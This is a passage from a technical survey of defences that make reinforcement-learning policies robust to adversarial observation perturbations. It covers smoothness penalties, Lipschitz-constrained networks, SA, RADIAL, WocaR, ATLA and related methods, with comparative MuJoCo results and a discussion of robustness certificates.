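The 2025 paper still describes WocaR as effective for on-policy learning, and attributes this to PPO combining the worst-case value with its ordinary one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the SAC version combined them too. A more likely explanation is that PPO measures its ordinary advantages on fresh episodes, which would limit the influence of a faulty critic. The problem has appeared only in off-policy learning with continuous actions and a separate policy network. WocaR-DQN, which is also off-policy, worked on Atari.

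VALT did better than WocaR-PPO in the 2025 tests. On HalfCheetah, the better version of VALT had a lowest return under attack of 4,647 after 1 million steps, compared with 1,566 for WocaR-PPO after 2 million. Some of VALT's advantage may come from SAC itself, because on Hopper, SAC without any defence had a lowest return under attack of 2,979, compared with 1,575 for WocaR-PPO.

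## Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits

The SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR all depend on the worst observation in a perturbation set. Another group of methods makes the policy smooth in general, so that similar observations lead to similar actions. Most of them come from robotics, where a policy that overreacts to small changes in its input makes the joints shake, which wears out the motors and wastes energy. Their designers want steady motion and usually have no adversary in mind, so the methods can compare actions at randomly chosen observations or limit the network's weights. Both take less computation than searching for the worst case.

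One early method falls between the two groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, wanted agents to learn from less data. They argued that physical systems mostly change smoothly, so a good policy should too, and training can ignore policies that don't. But their penalty uses a worst case and is almost the same as the SA regulariser, except that it averages the KL divergences in the two directions. Over ten training runs per task, it raised the mean clean return of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, on all four MuJoCo tasks shown. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the return also fell more slowly as random noise or an attack grew stronger. However, the attack was much like MAD, and the SA-PPO agent on Hopper also withstood MAD far better than it withstood RS.

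### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The policy $\mu(s) = 3s$ has a constant of 3. If a car's steering policy has a constant of 4 degrees per metre, a position error of half a metre can change the steering by at most 2 degrees, wherever the car is. For a differentiable policy and ordinary straight-line distance, $L$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix of derivatives $J$ can stretch a small input change, at any observation. For a single matrix, this factor is its largest singular value.

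A small global Lipschitz constant also restricts the policy where it should change sharply. The best policy for swinging a pendulum upright, for example, abruptly reverses the motor's torque at certain angles and speeds. A local constant covers only one region, so a policy can have a low constant in some regions and a high one in others.

### Penalties on action differences and gradients

The simplest approach is to penalise differences between the policy's actions at two observations. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CAPS, which adds two such terms:

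$$\frac{\lambda_T}{2}\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(s') \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_S}{2}\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(\tilde s) \rVert^2 .$$

The temporal term compares the actions at a state $s$ and at the next state $s'$. The spatial term compares the actions at $s$ and at $\tilde s$, a nearby point drawn from a normal distribution centred on $s$. A random point usually changes the action much less than the worst one does, so the spatial term can be small while the SA penalty is large.

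*L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) instead draws the nearby point from a box around $s$ whose size in each coordinate is the distance the state moved in one step. The policy then has to be smooth over the range of a single step but can change freely beyond it.

Lipschitz-constrained policies, which Chen, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalise the gradient of the log-policy with respect to the input:

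$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s) \rVert^2\bigr].$$

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient is $J^\top (a - \mu(s))/\sigma^2$. Its squared length, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ divided by $\sigma^2$. The penalty therefore covers every input direction, but it adds up the sensitivities rather than finding the direction in which the mean is most sensitive. A larger $\sigma$ also lowers the penalty, even if the mean is just as sensitive.

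The penalty only discourages large gradients at the states in the training data, so despite its name it does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. It also requires second derivatives, because training has to differentiate a gradient. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a humanoid that climbs steps and kerbs, but none of the paper's comparisons removes the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

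### Limits built into the network

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix $A$ by its largest singular value $\rho(A)$:

$$W = \frac{A}{\rho(A)} .$$

No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, and neither can a ReLU, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives a limit of $\gamma$. This limit holds for every input, whatever the training data, and requires no search or second derivatives. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses it in place of the gradient penalty to stop policies from relying on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot produce. The paper does not test the policies against an adversary.

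The product of the layers' largest singular values can be much larger than the network's actual sensitivity. In the earlier example of two equal hidden units that cancel, each layer has a largest singular value of $\sqrt 2$, so the product is 2, although the output never changes. Spectral normalisation would shrink these weights unnecessarily.

Other layers waste less of the allowance. A Cayley layer computes its weights from an unrestricted square matrix $P$ as

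$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}, \qquad A = P - P^\top,$$

which makes every singular value exactly 1, so the layer preserves all distances. A Sandwich layer limits the weights and the activation function together. Individual weight matrices can then have singular values above 1 as long as the layer as a whole does not increase distances.

*LipsNet*, by Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), rescales the network's output according to its gradient. The permitted sensitivity can vary from state to state, but the robot has to compute that gradient at every control step.

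### Random noise and adversaries

Robotics papers usually test smooth policies with random noise, which can make a policy look far safer than it is. Consider a policy whose action is the sum of 100 inputs, and let noise change each input independently by a uniform random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The noise in one input has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt 3$. Since the variances add, the action has a standard deviation of

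$$\sqrt{100} \times \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt 3} \approx 5.8\,\epsilon .$$

An adversary with the same budget raises every input by $\epsilon$ and moves the action by $100\epsilon$, about 17 times as far. Random testing would practically never find even half that shift, which is almost nine standard deviations. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 34 for a policy that adds up the 376 coordinates of a Humanoid observation.

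Another policy multiplies one input by 10 and ignores the other 99. The same noise gives its action a standard deviation of $5.8\epsilon$, but the worst perturbation moves the action by only $10\epsilon$. Random noise does not distinguish the two policies, and neither do most of the methods above. Both have the same CAPS spatial term on average, the same gradient penalty at equal $\sigma$, and a Lipschitz constant of 10 in straight-line distance.

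The constants differ, at 100 and 10, only if the input distance is the largest change in any coordinate, which is the distance most perturbation budgets use. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build their limit on this distance, which also makes the limit useful for certificates.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested built-in Lipschitz limits against noise and attacks. They trained PPO agents to play Pong, with four random initialisations per network. The last two columns give the smallest perturbation at which the agent lost on average, so higher values are better. The attack is projected gradient descent with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

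| Network | Lipschitz limit | Clean return | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 100 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | 2.08 |

The ordinary network lost to an attack about a fiftieth the size of the noise needed to beat it. The Cayley agent tolerated less noise than the ordinary network but withstood an attack twice as large.

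The Sandwich agent did best under both tests and gave up less than a point of clean return. The agent trained with spectral normalisation and a limit of 20 lost almost every point. Smoothness alone does not explain this, because the Sandwich agent won easily with a network about as smooth. The largest sensitivity that Barbara and colleagues could find was 6.90 for the Sandwich network and 6.05 for the spectrally normalised one. They attribute the difference in results to spectral normalisation restricting training to a small set of very smooth policies, none of them good.

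Barbara and colleagues also trained agents to swing up a pendulum, and attacked them by following the gradient of the return through the simulator. Unlike the attack in Pong, this one takes future steps into account. Without an attack, a Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz limit of 4 had a return of −157, against −153 for an ordinary network. It also kept the pendulum upright under an attack that made the ordinary network fail. Lowering the limit to 3 harmed performance. These results are encouraging, but they don't cover learned attacks such as SA-RL, which Barbara and colleagues did not test.

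### Humanoid locomotion

The experiments on robots since 2025 mostly measure how smoothly the robot moves. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow random walking commands in 1,024 parallel environments. One version penalised sensitivity above a single limit of 2, and three others used limits that differed by direction. All four versions and the baseline earned very similar rewards for following the commands. Average energy use was 7.58 in the baseline, 5.09 with the single limit and between 4.77 and 4.99 with the others. The limits made the actions less jittery but the joint velocities slightly more so.

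The directional limits apply to the robot's stiffness, which is not the same as sensitivity. The policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a low-level controller pulls the joint towards it. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is

$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p(1 - \alpha J),$$

where $K_p$ is the controller's own stiffness, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor of 0.25, and $J$ is the policy's sensitivity to the joint's position. A policy that ignores the joint's position has $J = 0$ and the full stiffness. Halving the stiffness requires $J = 2$, so that the target yields as the joint moves. A softer robot can therefore be more sensitive to a false position reading. He and Nakamura tested pushes and hanging weights, but not false observations.

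*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient penalty with direct limits on the robot's motion, such as joint acceleration. In simulation on flat ground, with three training runs per method, the upper-body actions changed at a rate of 4.57 with a basic penalty in the reward, 1.76 with the gradient penalty, 1.72 with smoothness terms in the reward and 0.65 with direct limits. The comparison covered motion and energy, but not task return or attacks. Direct limits apply only to motion that occurs in training, so the policy could still react sharply to a false observation it did not receive in training.

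### The 2026 redesign of L2C2

L2C2 often failed to make policies smoother. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found three faults in its implementation.

- The penalty was meant to count more for sampled points closer to the true state, with distance measured by the largest coordinate. With 100 coordinates, the largest one averages 99 per cent of its maximum, so nearly every sample got the lowest weight. The new version rescales the distance.
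- The measure of difference between two policies could not exceed 1, so it gave almost no gradient where the policies differed most. KL divergence replaces it.
- Averaging over the batch let many smooth states hide a few very sensitive ones. The new version uses $T \ln \sum_i \exp(\ell_i / T)$, where $\ell_i$ is the weighted penalty for sample $i$ and $T$ is the batch average. This gives the largest penalties the most influence.

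The last change moves the method towards a worst case, but only among randomly sampled points. It does not search for a harmful observation.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the new version on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the observations. Actions became smoother in all six combinations, and the return rose in all except Hopper with one of the algorithms. On Ant, which rewards speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return. The gradient penalty caused jitter on a double pendulum. They attribute this to the penalty covering only an extremely small neighbourhood of each state, while the noise reaches further. They did not test against an adversary.

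### Smoothing over time alone

Researchers have usually paired the temporal penalty with a spatial one, because the temporal penalty restricts the policy only in the directions in which the state moves. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that the temporal penalty also has a spatial effect. If two states $u$ and $v$ can both lead to the same next state $s'$, the penalty pulls their actions towards the action at $s'$, and so towards each other.

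Let $L_T$ be the average of $\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(s') \rVert^2$ over steps, and $L_S$ the average of $\lVert \mu(u) - \mu(v) \rVert^2$ over pairs drawn independently from the states that lead to the same $s'$. Ahn and colleagues prove that

$$L_S \le 2L_T .$$

For a given $s'$, the average squared distance between two independent draws is twice their variance. The variance is at most the average squared distance to any fixed point, including $\mu(s')$. Averaging over $s'$ gives the result.

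Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal penalty and raises its weight steadily from zero during training. They tested it with PPO and SAC on five tasks, with ten training runs each. CATS reduced their measure of rapid action changes by 63 per cent on average, and it raised the mean clean return above that of the unpenalised agent in all ten combinations of algorithm and task. Their choice of penalty weight contributed to the higher returns, since they took the smoothest setting whose return was not clearly below the unpenalised agent's. Applying the final weight from the start lowered the return of SAC on Ant to 2,572, compared with 3,656 without a penalty and 4,251 with CATS.

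They then added uniform noise of up to half of each input's standard deviation. The table gives the return without noise, then with it.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1,343 | 2,440 / 1,500 | 3,002 / 1,743 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1,114 | 2,856 / 1,063 | 3,046 / 1,846 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 / 1,652 | 3,626 / 2,398 | 4,071 / 2,427 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 / 2,902 | 4,651 / 3,082 | 4,714 / 3,583 |

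CATS also lowered the policy's sensitivity to noise about as much as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except with SAC on a lunar-landing task. It helped on a real robot arm too, which had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for a second. The arm succeeded on 72 per cent of 36 targets with CATS, 50 per cent with CAPS and 8 per cent with ordinary PPO.

Ahn and colleagues tested only random noise, and their theorem does not rule out a harmful perturbation. Suppose that in the 100-input policy's task, half of the inputs always rise by as much as the other half fall. Their sum never changes along a trajectory, so $L_T$ and $L_S$ are both 0. An adversary that raises all 100 inputs by $\epsilon$ still moves the action by $100\epsilon$.

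## How the penalties compare and combine under strong attacks

The original papers on SA, RADIAL and WocaR used different attacks and training lengths, so their results can't be used to rank the three penalties. Two later studies trained agents with each penalty on the same MuJoCo tasks and attacked them with RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. One study also combined the penalties and gave a theoretical reason why this should help.

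### What the unifying bounds explain

As before, $G$ is the return that a policy $\pi$ loses to its strongest adversary. Let $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ be the policy that the attacked agent in effect follows. A standard identity gives the loss exactly:

$$G = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{attacked},\; a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\bigl[A^\pi(s,a)\bigr].$$

Both the states and the actions come from the attacked agent. $A^\pi$ is the ordinary advantage, so the identity adds up how much worse than usual these actions are. Training cannot compute this average because its episodes come from the clean agent. Andam and colleagues therefore take the states from clean episodes and add a term that covers the error:

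$$G \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{clean},\; a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\bigl[A^\pi(s,a)\bigr] \;+\; \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\delta .$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\bar\delta$ is again the average total variation distance between the clean and attacked policies. The expectation is the RADIAL loss for PPO without clipping, and the $\bar\delta$ term is an SA penalty. In training, RADIAL uses the most harmful probability for each action separately, which can only raise its term, so the inequality still holds.

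For the car, the RADIAL term measures how much harm false GPS readings do on the roads the car normally takes. The SA term limits how often the attacked car leaves those roads, and treats every place it then reaches as the worst case. Training with RADIAL alone does not limit how often the car leaves its normal roads. Andam and colleagues prove a similar inequality for WocaR's policy term, but it reduces to the SA bound, as shown earlier.

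The RADIAL bound is a good reason to add an SA penalty to RADIAL, but not to add RADIAL to an SA penalty, which already has its own bound. The RADIAL bound can even be looser than the SA bound. For example, if the discount factor is 0.99, rewards have size at most 1, no action is more than 5 better or worse than the policy's average, and the distance is 0.001 in every state, the SA bound limits the loss to 20. In the RADIAL bound, the SA term alone is 99, and the RADIAL term can change the total by at most 1.

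Advantages can give a much tighter limit than either. They average to zero under the clean policy, so moving 0.001 of the probability from the best action to the worst lowers the average by at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. By the exact identity, the loss is at most 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1. But this limit holds only if the distance is small in every state, including those the agent reaches only under attack, whereas Andam and colleagues' bounds use only the average distance over clean episodes.

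None of these bounds covers the clean return. The bounds make it plausible that an SA penalty will help RADIAL, but only experiments can show by how much, or whether the combination beats the SA penalty alone.

### Two comparisons

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) reports results for a typical training run. The researchers trained 17 agents per method using the original code. They attacked every agent with random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and RS, and picked the agent with the median result. They used SA-RL and PA-AD, which take a lot of compute to train, only on that agent. Most agents trained for 2 million steps, or 10 million on Ant, but RADIAL agents trained for 4 million on the other three tasks.

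Andam and colleagues looked for the best agent that each method could produce in 2 million steps. They trained agents with many different settings, kept those with a high clean return, and discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. Each remaining agent faced 2,328 attackers trained against it: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from RS. The full set took about 1,400 processor hours per agent. For each method, they reported the agent with the best return under attack.

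The table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under any attack. "Median" rows come from the 2025 experiments and "selected" rows from Andam and colleagues. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two tasks.

| Task and agent | PPO | SA | RADIAL | WocaR, no SA | WocaR + SA | RADIAL + SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, median | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | – | 3,629 / 1,171 | – |
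| Hopper, selected | – | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 2,877 / 1,054 |
| Walker2d, median | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | – | 4,226 / 1,064 | – |
| Walker2d, selected | – | 6,129 / 401 | 3,114 / 543 | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| HalfCheetah, median | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | – | 4,723 / 2,270 | – |
| HalfCheetah, selected | – | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 | 5,272 / 4,614 |
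| Ant, median | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | – | 4,069 / 1,830 | – |

Every penalty improved on ordinary PPO under attack, by a wide margin except for RADIAL on Walker2d. But the median agents still lost between 46 and 83 per cent of their clean return. Neither SA nor RADIAL is consistently better. SA did clearly better on Hopper in both studies, RADIAL was slightly ahead for the selected agents on the other two tasks, and the two were level on Ant.

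Every method did poorly on Hopper under attack. No agent in the table scored above 1,286 in either study, well below the 2,390 that Liang and colleagues had reported for WocaR.

### Why the two studies disagree

The largest disagreements are on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where some selected agents kept three or four times as much return as the median agents. Andam and colleagues used far more attackers, which should have lowered their figures, but choosing the best agent raises them, and the effect can be large when training runs vary. If a method's lowest return were equally likely to fall anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000, the median agent would score about 3,000, while the best of 20 would score about 4,800 on average.

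For someone who will train only one agent, the median score is a better guide than the selected agent's score, which suits someone who can train many agents and attack them all before choosing. Even then, the selected agent's score is probably a little too high, because the same attacks both select the agent and provide its score, and an agent can be selected partly because its attackers trained badly. Testing it against newly trained attackers would give a fairer estimate.

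Each median agent is the median under the four attacks that need less computation, so it may not be the median under SA-RL or PA-AD. On Walker2d, RS lowered the SA agent's return only to 2,775, while PA-AD lowered it to 997. Another of the 17 agents might have done much better or worse against PA-AD.

The two studies also average episodes differently. The 2025 experiments report the ordinary mean over 50 episodes, while Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. If a robot falls early in 80 per cent of its episodes, with a return of 200, and walks well in the rest, with a return of 6,000, its mean is 1,360 but its interquartile mean is 200. The selected SA agent on Walker2d resembles this robot, as its return of 401 had a standard deviation of 2,097. Its ordinary mean may well have been higher than the median agent's 997.

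Differences in code are harder to assess. The released RADIAL code uses a longer formula than the original paper, as Andam and colleagues found when they rewrote the method for their paper on importance sampling. The longer formula takes the worst value over the lower bound on the action's probability, the upper bound and the unperturbed probability. The worst value always occurs at the bound used in the original formula, so the two losses are equal. The longer formula therefore cannot explain why RADIAL kept a reward of 1,327 on HalfCheetah in one study and 4,028 in the other.

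### How a few attackers can decide the result

The SA agent's lowest return on Walker2d, 401, reflects the effect of only a small number of attackers. Andam and colleagues averaged each agent's returns over only the strongest attackers, varying the share from 1 to 10 per cent. The SA agent had a higher average than their importance-sampling agent, whose return never fell below 2,155, whenever the share was above 2 per cent. The SA agent's average over the strongest 3 per cent of attackers, about 70 of them, was therefore more than 2,155.

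A smaller evaluation could easily have missed this failure. Earlier studies used 30 to 216 attackers. If 1 per cent of attackers can break an agent, 30 chosen at random will all fail 74 per cent of the time, and 216 will all fail 11 per cent of the time. Designers of a system that must never fail should look at the lowest return, but an average over the worst few per cent of returns may be more useful if the attacker has little chance to tune the attack.

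Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 different settings against each of six defences, and found that the most damaging 5 per cent of settings overlapped very little between defences. Reusing settings tuned on one defence will therefore tend to make the others look safer than they are.

Random searches of up to 56 RS settings never found a stronger attack on a PA-ATLA agent than the full grid of settings did, although the larger searches came closer.

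### WocaR with and without its penalty

The agents that Andam and colleagues call WocaR have the worst-case critic and the policy term but lack the SA-style penalty that Liang and colleagues included in the full method, so the table lists them as "WocaR, no SA". The median WocaR agents have the penalty, so they belong in the same column as the selected agents with both terms.

Even the results in that column are not for the method as published, because the released code leaves out the importance weights, according to Andam and colleagues. The contribution of these weights is therefore unclear.

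The results without the penalty contradict the 2022 ablation on Hopper, where WocaR without its penalty still beat attack-driven agents that had one. In the 2026 tests on the same task, WocaR without its penalty scored only 596, less than either of the attack-driven agents, which also had no penalty.

The stronger attacks are one likely reason, and a change in the critic may be another. The critic uses the set of actions that an adversary could induce. The released code computes this set for a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, although the attacks in the tests had budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. Andam and colleagues instead raised the perturbation to the full budget during training.

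The larger perturbation follows the theory more closely but may make the critic less useful. Without an SA penalty, the policy can be so sensitive, and the bounds so loose, that almost every action looks inducible. The critic then estimates what happens if the agent acts as badly as possible from the next step on. That estimate hardly depends on the policy, so it provides little information about how to make the policy more robust. A perturbation of 0.01 would make fewer actions look inducible. Running the 2022 ablation with both perturbation sizes against the larger set of attackers would test this explanation.

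### What combining the penalties adds

Adding an SA penalty to RADIAL or to WocaR's policy term raised the return under all three types of attack on all three tasks. The lowest return rose by 555 on Hopper, 4,259 on Walker2d and 4,486 on HalfCheetah for WocaR, and by 195, 3,434 and 586 for RADIAL. This agrees with the theory, since the SA penalty limits a danger that RADIAL and the policy term do not.

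These gains are measured against agents without an SA penalty, so they do not show what the other terms add to it. For the selected agents, the comparison with SA alone is as follows:

- On Hopper, WocaR's policy term raised the lowest return by 22 and RADIAL lowered it by 75. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between episodes.
- On HalfCheetah, WocaR's term added 601 and RADIAL added 818.
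- On Walker2d, WocaR's term added 4,043 and RADIAL added 3,576.

The same comparison can be made for WocaR with the median agents. Its policy term added 827 on HalfCheetah and 67 on Walker2d, but the agents with it did slightly worse on Hopper and 525 worse on Ant. Both studies therefore found a clear benefit on HalfCheetah and none on Hopper, and their results differ only on Walker2d.

The very large gain on Walker2d probably arises mainly because the SA agent's penalty was weak, not because two penalties were combined. The selected SA agent had a clean return of 6,129, far higher than any median agent's, which suggests a weak penalty. Andam and colleagues tried penalty weights of at most 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues had searched up to 1 in 2020, though the scales may not match exactly. Andam and colleagues also selected for clean return first, which favours weak penalties. When they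 let the weight adapt during training, an agent with only the SA penalty kept a return of 3,866 on Walker2d, so most of the gain does not require a second penalty.

Combining penalties sometimes lowers the clean return. On Walker2d, adding the SA penalty to WocaR lowered the clean return by 1,603 and raised the lowest return by 4,259. The combination therefore has the higher expected return only if the strongest attack occurs in more than 1,603/(1,603 + 4,259), or about 27 per cent, of episodes. Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL raised both the clean and the lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

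Adding RADIAL or WocaR to SA requires little extra computation. Andam and colleagues report training times of 2.2 hours for SA alone, 2.5 hours for RADIAL with SA and 2.8 hours for WocaR with SA.

### Attack-driven training

Penalties on sensitivity make the network react less to a false observation. They don't directly teach the agent what to do when its observations may be false. Zhang and colleagues used the grid world described earlier to stress this difference in 2021. Previous attempts to train on attacked observations had mostly used gradient attacks that were too weak. Their own method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains an SA-RL adversary alongside the agent:

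1. With the agent fixed, the adversary perturbs its observations for a batch of steps, and PPO updates the adversary.
2. With the adversary fixed, the agent runs for another batch on perturbed observations, and PPO updates the agent.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends.

An agent facing a fixed adversary cannot tell the true state from a single observation, but earlier observations and actions may help it infer that state. If the car was two metres from the wall a moment ago and has hardly moved, a reading of five metres must be false. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent a recurrent network, which has a memory, and found it more robust than an ordinary one. They also combined ATLA with an SA penalty and reported that this gave the best results at the time.

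PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's adversary with PA-AD, which is easier to train when observations have hundreds of coordinates. In both methods, training the adversary for as many steps as the agent doubles the total number of steps.

Advis, the importance-sampling method mentioned earlier, reweights ordinary episodes to estimate the return under attack. Andam and colleagues class it as a penalty because it adds a loss computed on those episodes. For each step, it divides the probability of the agent's action under attack, computed using RADIAL's worst-case bounds, by the action's probability under the policy that collected the episode. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight. The loss can maximise the estimated return or penalise its distance from the clean return. No version of the loss was best on every task.

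In the earlier RADIAL example, a good action was 0.87 times as probable under attack. The weight falls to 0.25 after ten such steps and to less than one millionth after a hundred. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, raise the budget gradually, and divide by the sum of the weights. Shorter stretches make the estimate steadier but capture less of the long-term damage the method is meant to measure.

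There are two other reasons the estimate isn't a true worst-case return. RADIAL's bounds assume a different false observation for each action, so the resulting probabilities need not add up to 1 or match any real adversary. Reweighting can only use events that occurred in the clean episodes. If the car never came near the wall in those episodes, reweighting can't show what an attack would do there.

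Andam and colleagues tested all three methods with the same 2,328 attackers per agent. The returns below again list the clean return first, then the lowest return under attack. The hours are training times on HalfCheetah.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 4.6 |
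| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 0.9 |

ATLA had high clean returns but gave little protection on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, probably because the agent learns to resist the one adversary it trains with, while a new attacker can find a different weakness. PA-ATLA did better on both tasks but took nearly four times as long to train as ordinary PPO, which needed 1.2 hours.

Attack-driven training does worse in these results than in earlier ones. In the 2022 WocaR comparison, PA-ATLA kept 1.4 to 2.5 times as much return under attack on the same tasks as it did in the 2026 tests. Its agents trained for 5 million steps in the 2022 comparison and 2 million in the 2026 tests. Earlier studies also often added an SA penalty to such methods, which Andam and colleagues left out to measure each method alone. The 2026 figures therefore suggest that ATLA and PA-ATLA do not replace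 a penalty, but they don't rule out that these methods work well when combined with one.

On all three tasks, Advis's lowest return was higher than that of any other single method. It also trained fastest, partly because it ran five simulations in parallel while the others ran two. With a batch size closer to theirs, it took 1.7 hours, still less than any other robust method. Its lead depends on the attack budget. Under the RS attack on Hopper, its return was 1,613 at a budget of 0.075, compared with 1,363 for SA. At a budget of 0.1, the two nearly tied, with returns of 1,116 and 1,079.

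The two 2026 papers report identical figures for SA alone and for RADIAL and WocaR without SA. The papers are therefore not independent tests, but the shared figures make it reasonable to compare Advis with the combined penalties. Advis did better than they did on Hopper, by about 420. It scored 503 less than RADIAL with SA on HalfCheetah and 2,289 less than WocaR with SA on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues tested Advis without an SA penalty. Adding one might improve Advis, as it improved the others.

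### Evidence from benchmark libraries

Much of the disagreement over these methods comes from differences in code and evaluation, and several groups released shared libraries in 2026 to reduce it. Andam and colleagues' library, advrl, implements each main penalty and attack separately. Two others include their own test results, but neither set compares SA, RADIAL and WocaR.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, studied filters that alter each observation before an already trained agent sees it. They tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on a moon-landing task and a motorway-driving task. Some filters harmed the agent more than the attacks did. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, performed consistently well. But *RoAd-RL*'s gradient attacks target the agent's network without accounting for the filter. An adversary that knew about the averaging could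 push every observation in the same direction, shifting the average by the full budget. The averaging also makes the agent react to slightly old information. These results are therefore weak evidence that a filter could replace a training penalty.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of disturbances, including false observations, altered actions, changed physics and delays. Its 17 robust algorithms include ATLA and ATLA-SA, which adds an SA penalty and a recurrent network to ATLA. ATLA-SA was the best of the online methods when observations or actions were disturbed. This supports combining attack-driven training with a penalty, although the recurrent network may account for part of the advantage. The tests used noise and bounded attacks computed from the current state, not the large sets of learned attackers in Andam and colleagues' work.

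Across all tasks, robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level of disturbance. Their average lead, on a scale set by fixed reference returns for each task, fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest. Methods that protected against false observations did not reliably protect against other problems. On Hopper, delays reduced the scores of the strongest methods, including ATLA-SA, by about two-thirds, and changes in the physics reduced them by even more.

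## What robustness certificates guarantee

Surviving attacks never proves that a policy is safe. A certificate is a proof that covers every allowed perturbation at once. Papers use the word for very different guarantees, as these claims about the car illustrate:

- At this position, no GPS error of up to half a metre can change the steering.
- In this episode, no sequence of such errors can lower the return below 80.
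- The car will drive safely from positions that nobody has tested.

Network bounds such as those from IBP provide guarantees about a single action. Bounding the return requires more, usually a search through every outcome the adversary could cause or statistics from many episodes. None of the methods below proves that a policy is safe in untested states, although some of their guarantees partly extend to them.

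### Certified actions and worst-case rewards

Bounds certify a DQN agent's action if the lower limit on that action's $Q$-value is above the upper limit for every other action. The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the bounds certify the agent's action.

In a deterministic environment, a rate of 100 per cent also certifies the return. The adversary cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. A single uncertified step breaks this argument, because a different action can take the agent to states where nobody has computed any bounds. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) raises this objection to step-by-step certificates. In a random environment, even a rate of 100 per cent covers only the random events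 that occurred in the tested episodes.

A perfect certification rate doesn't imply a good policy. A policy that ignored the screen would also have a perfect rate, and attacks on its observations wouldn't change its return. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one Freeway agent with the version of RADIAL that bounds the whole DQN loss. Its certification rate was 100 per cent, but its return was 21.75 with or without an attack, compared with 33.9 for ordinary DQN without an attack.

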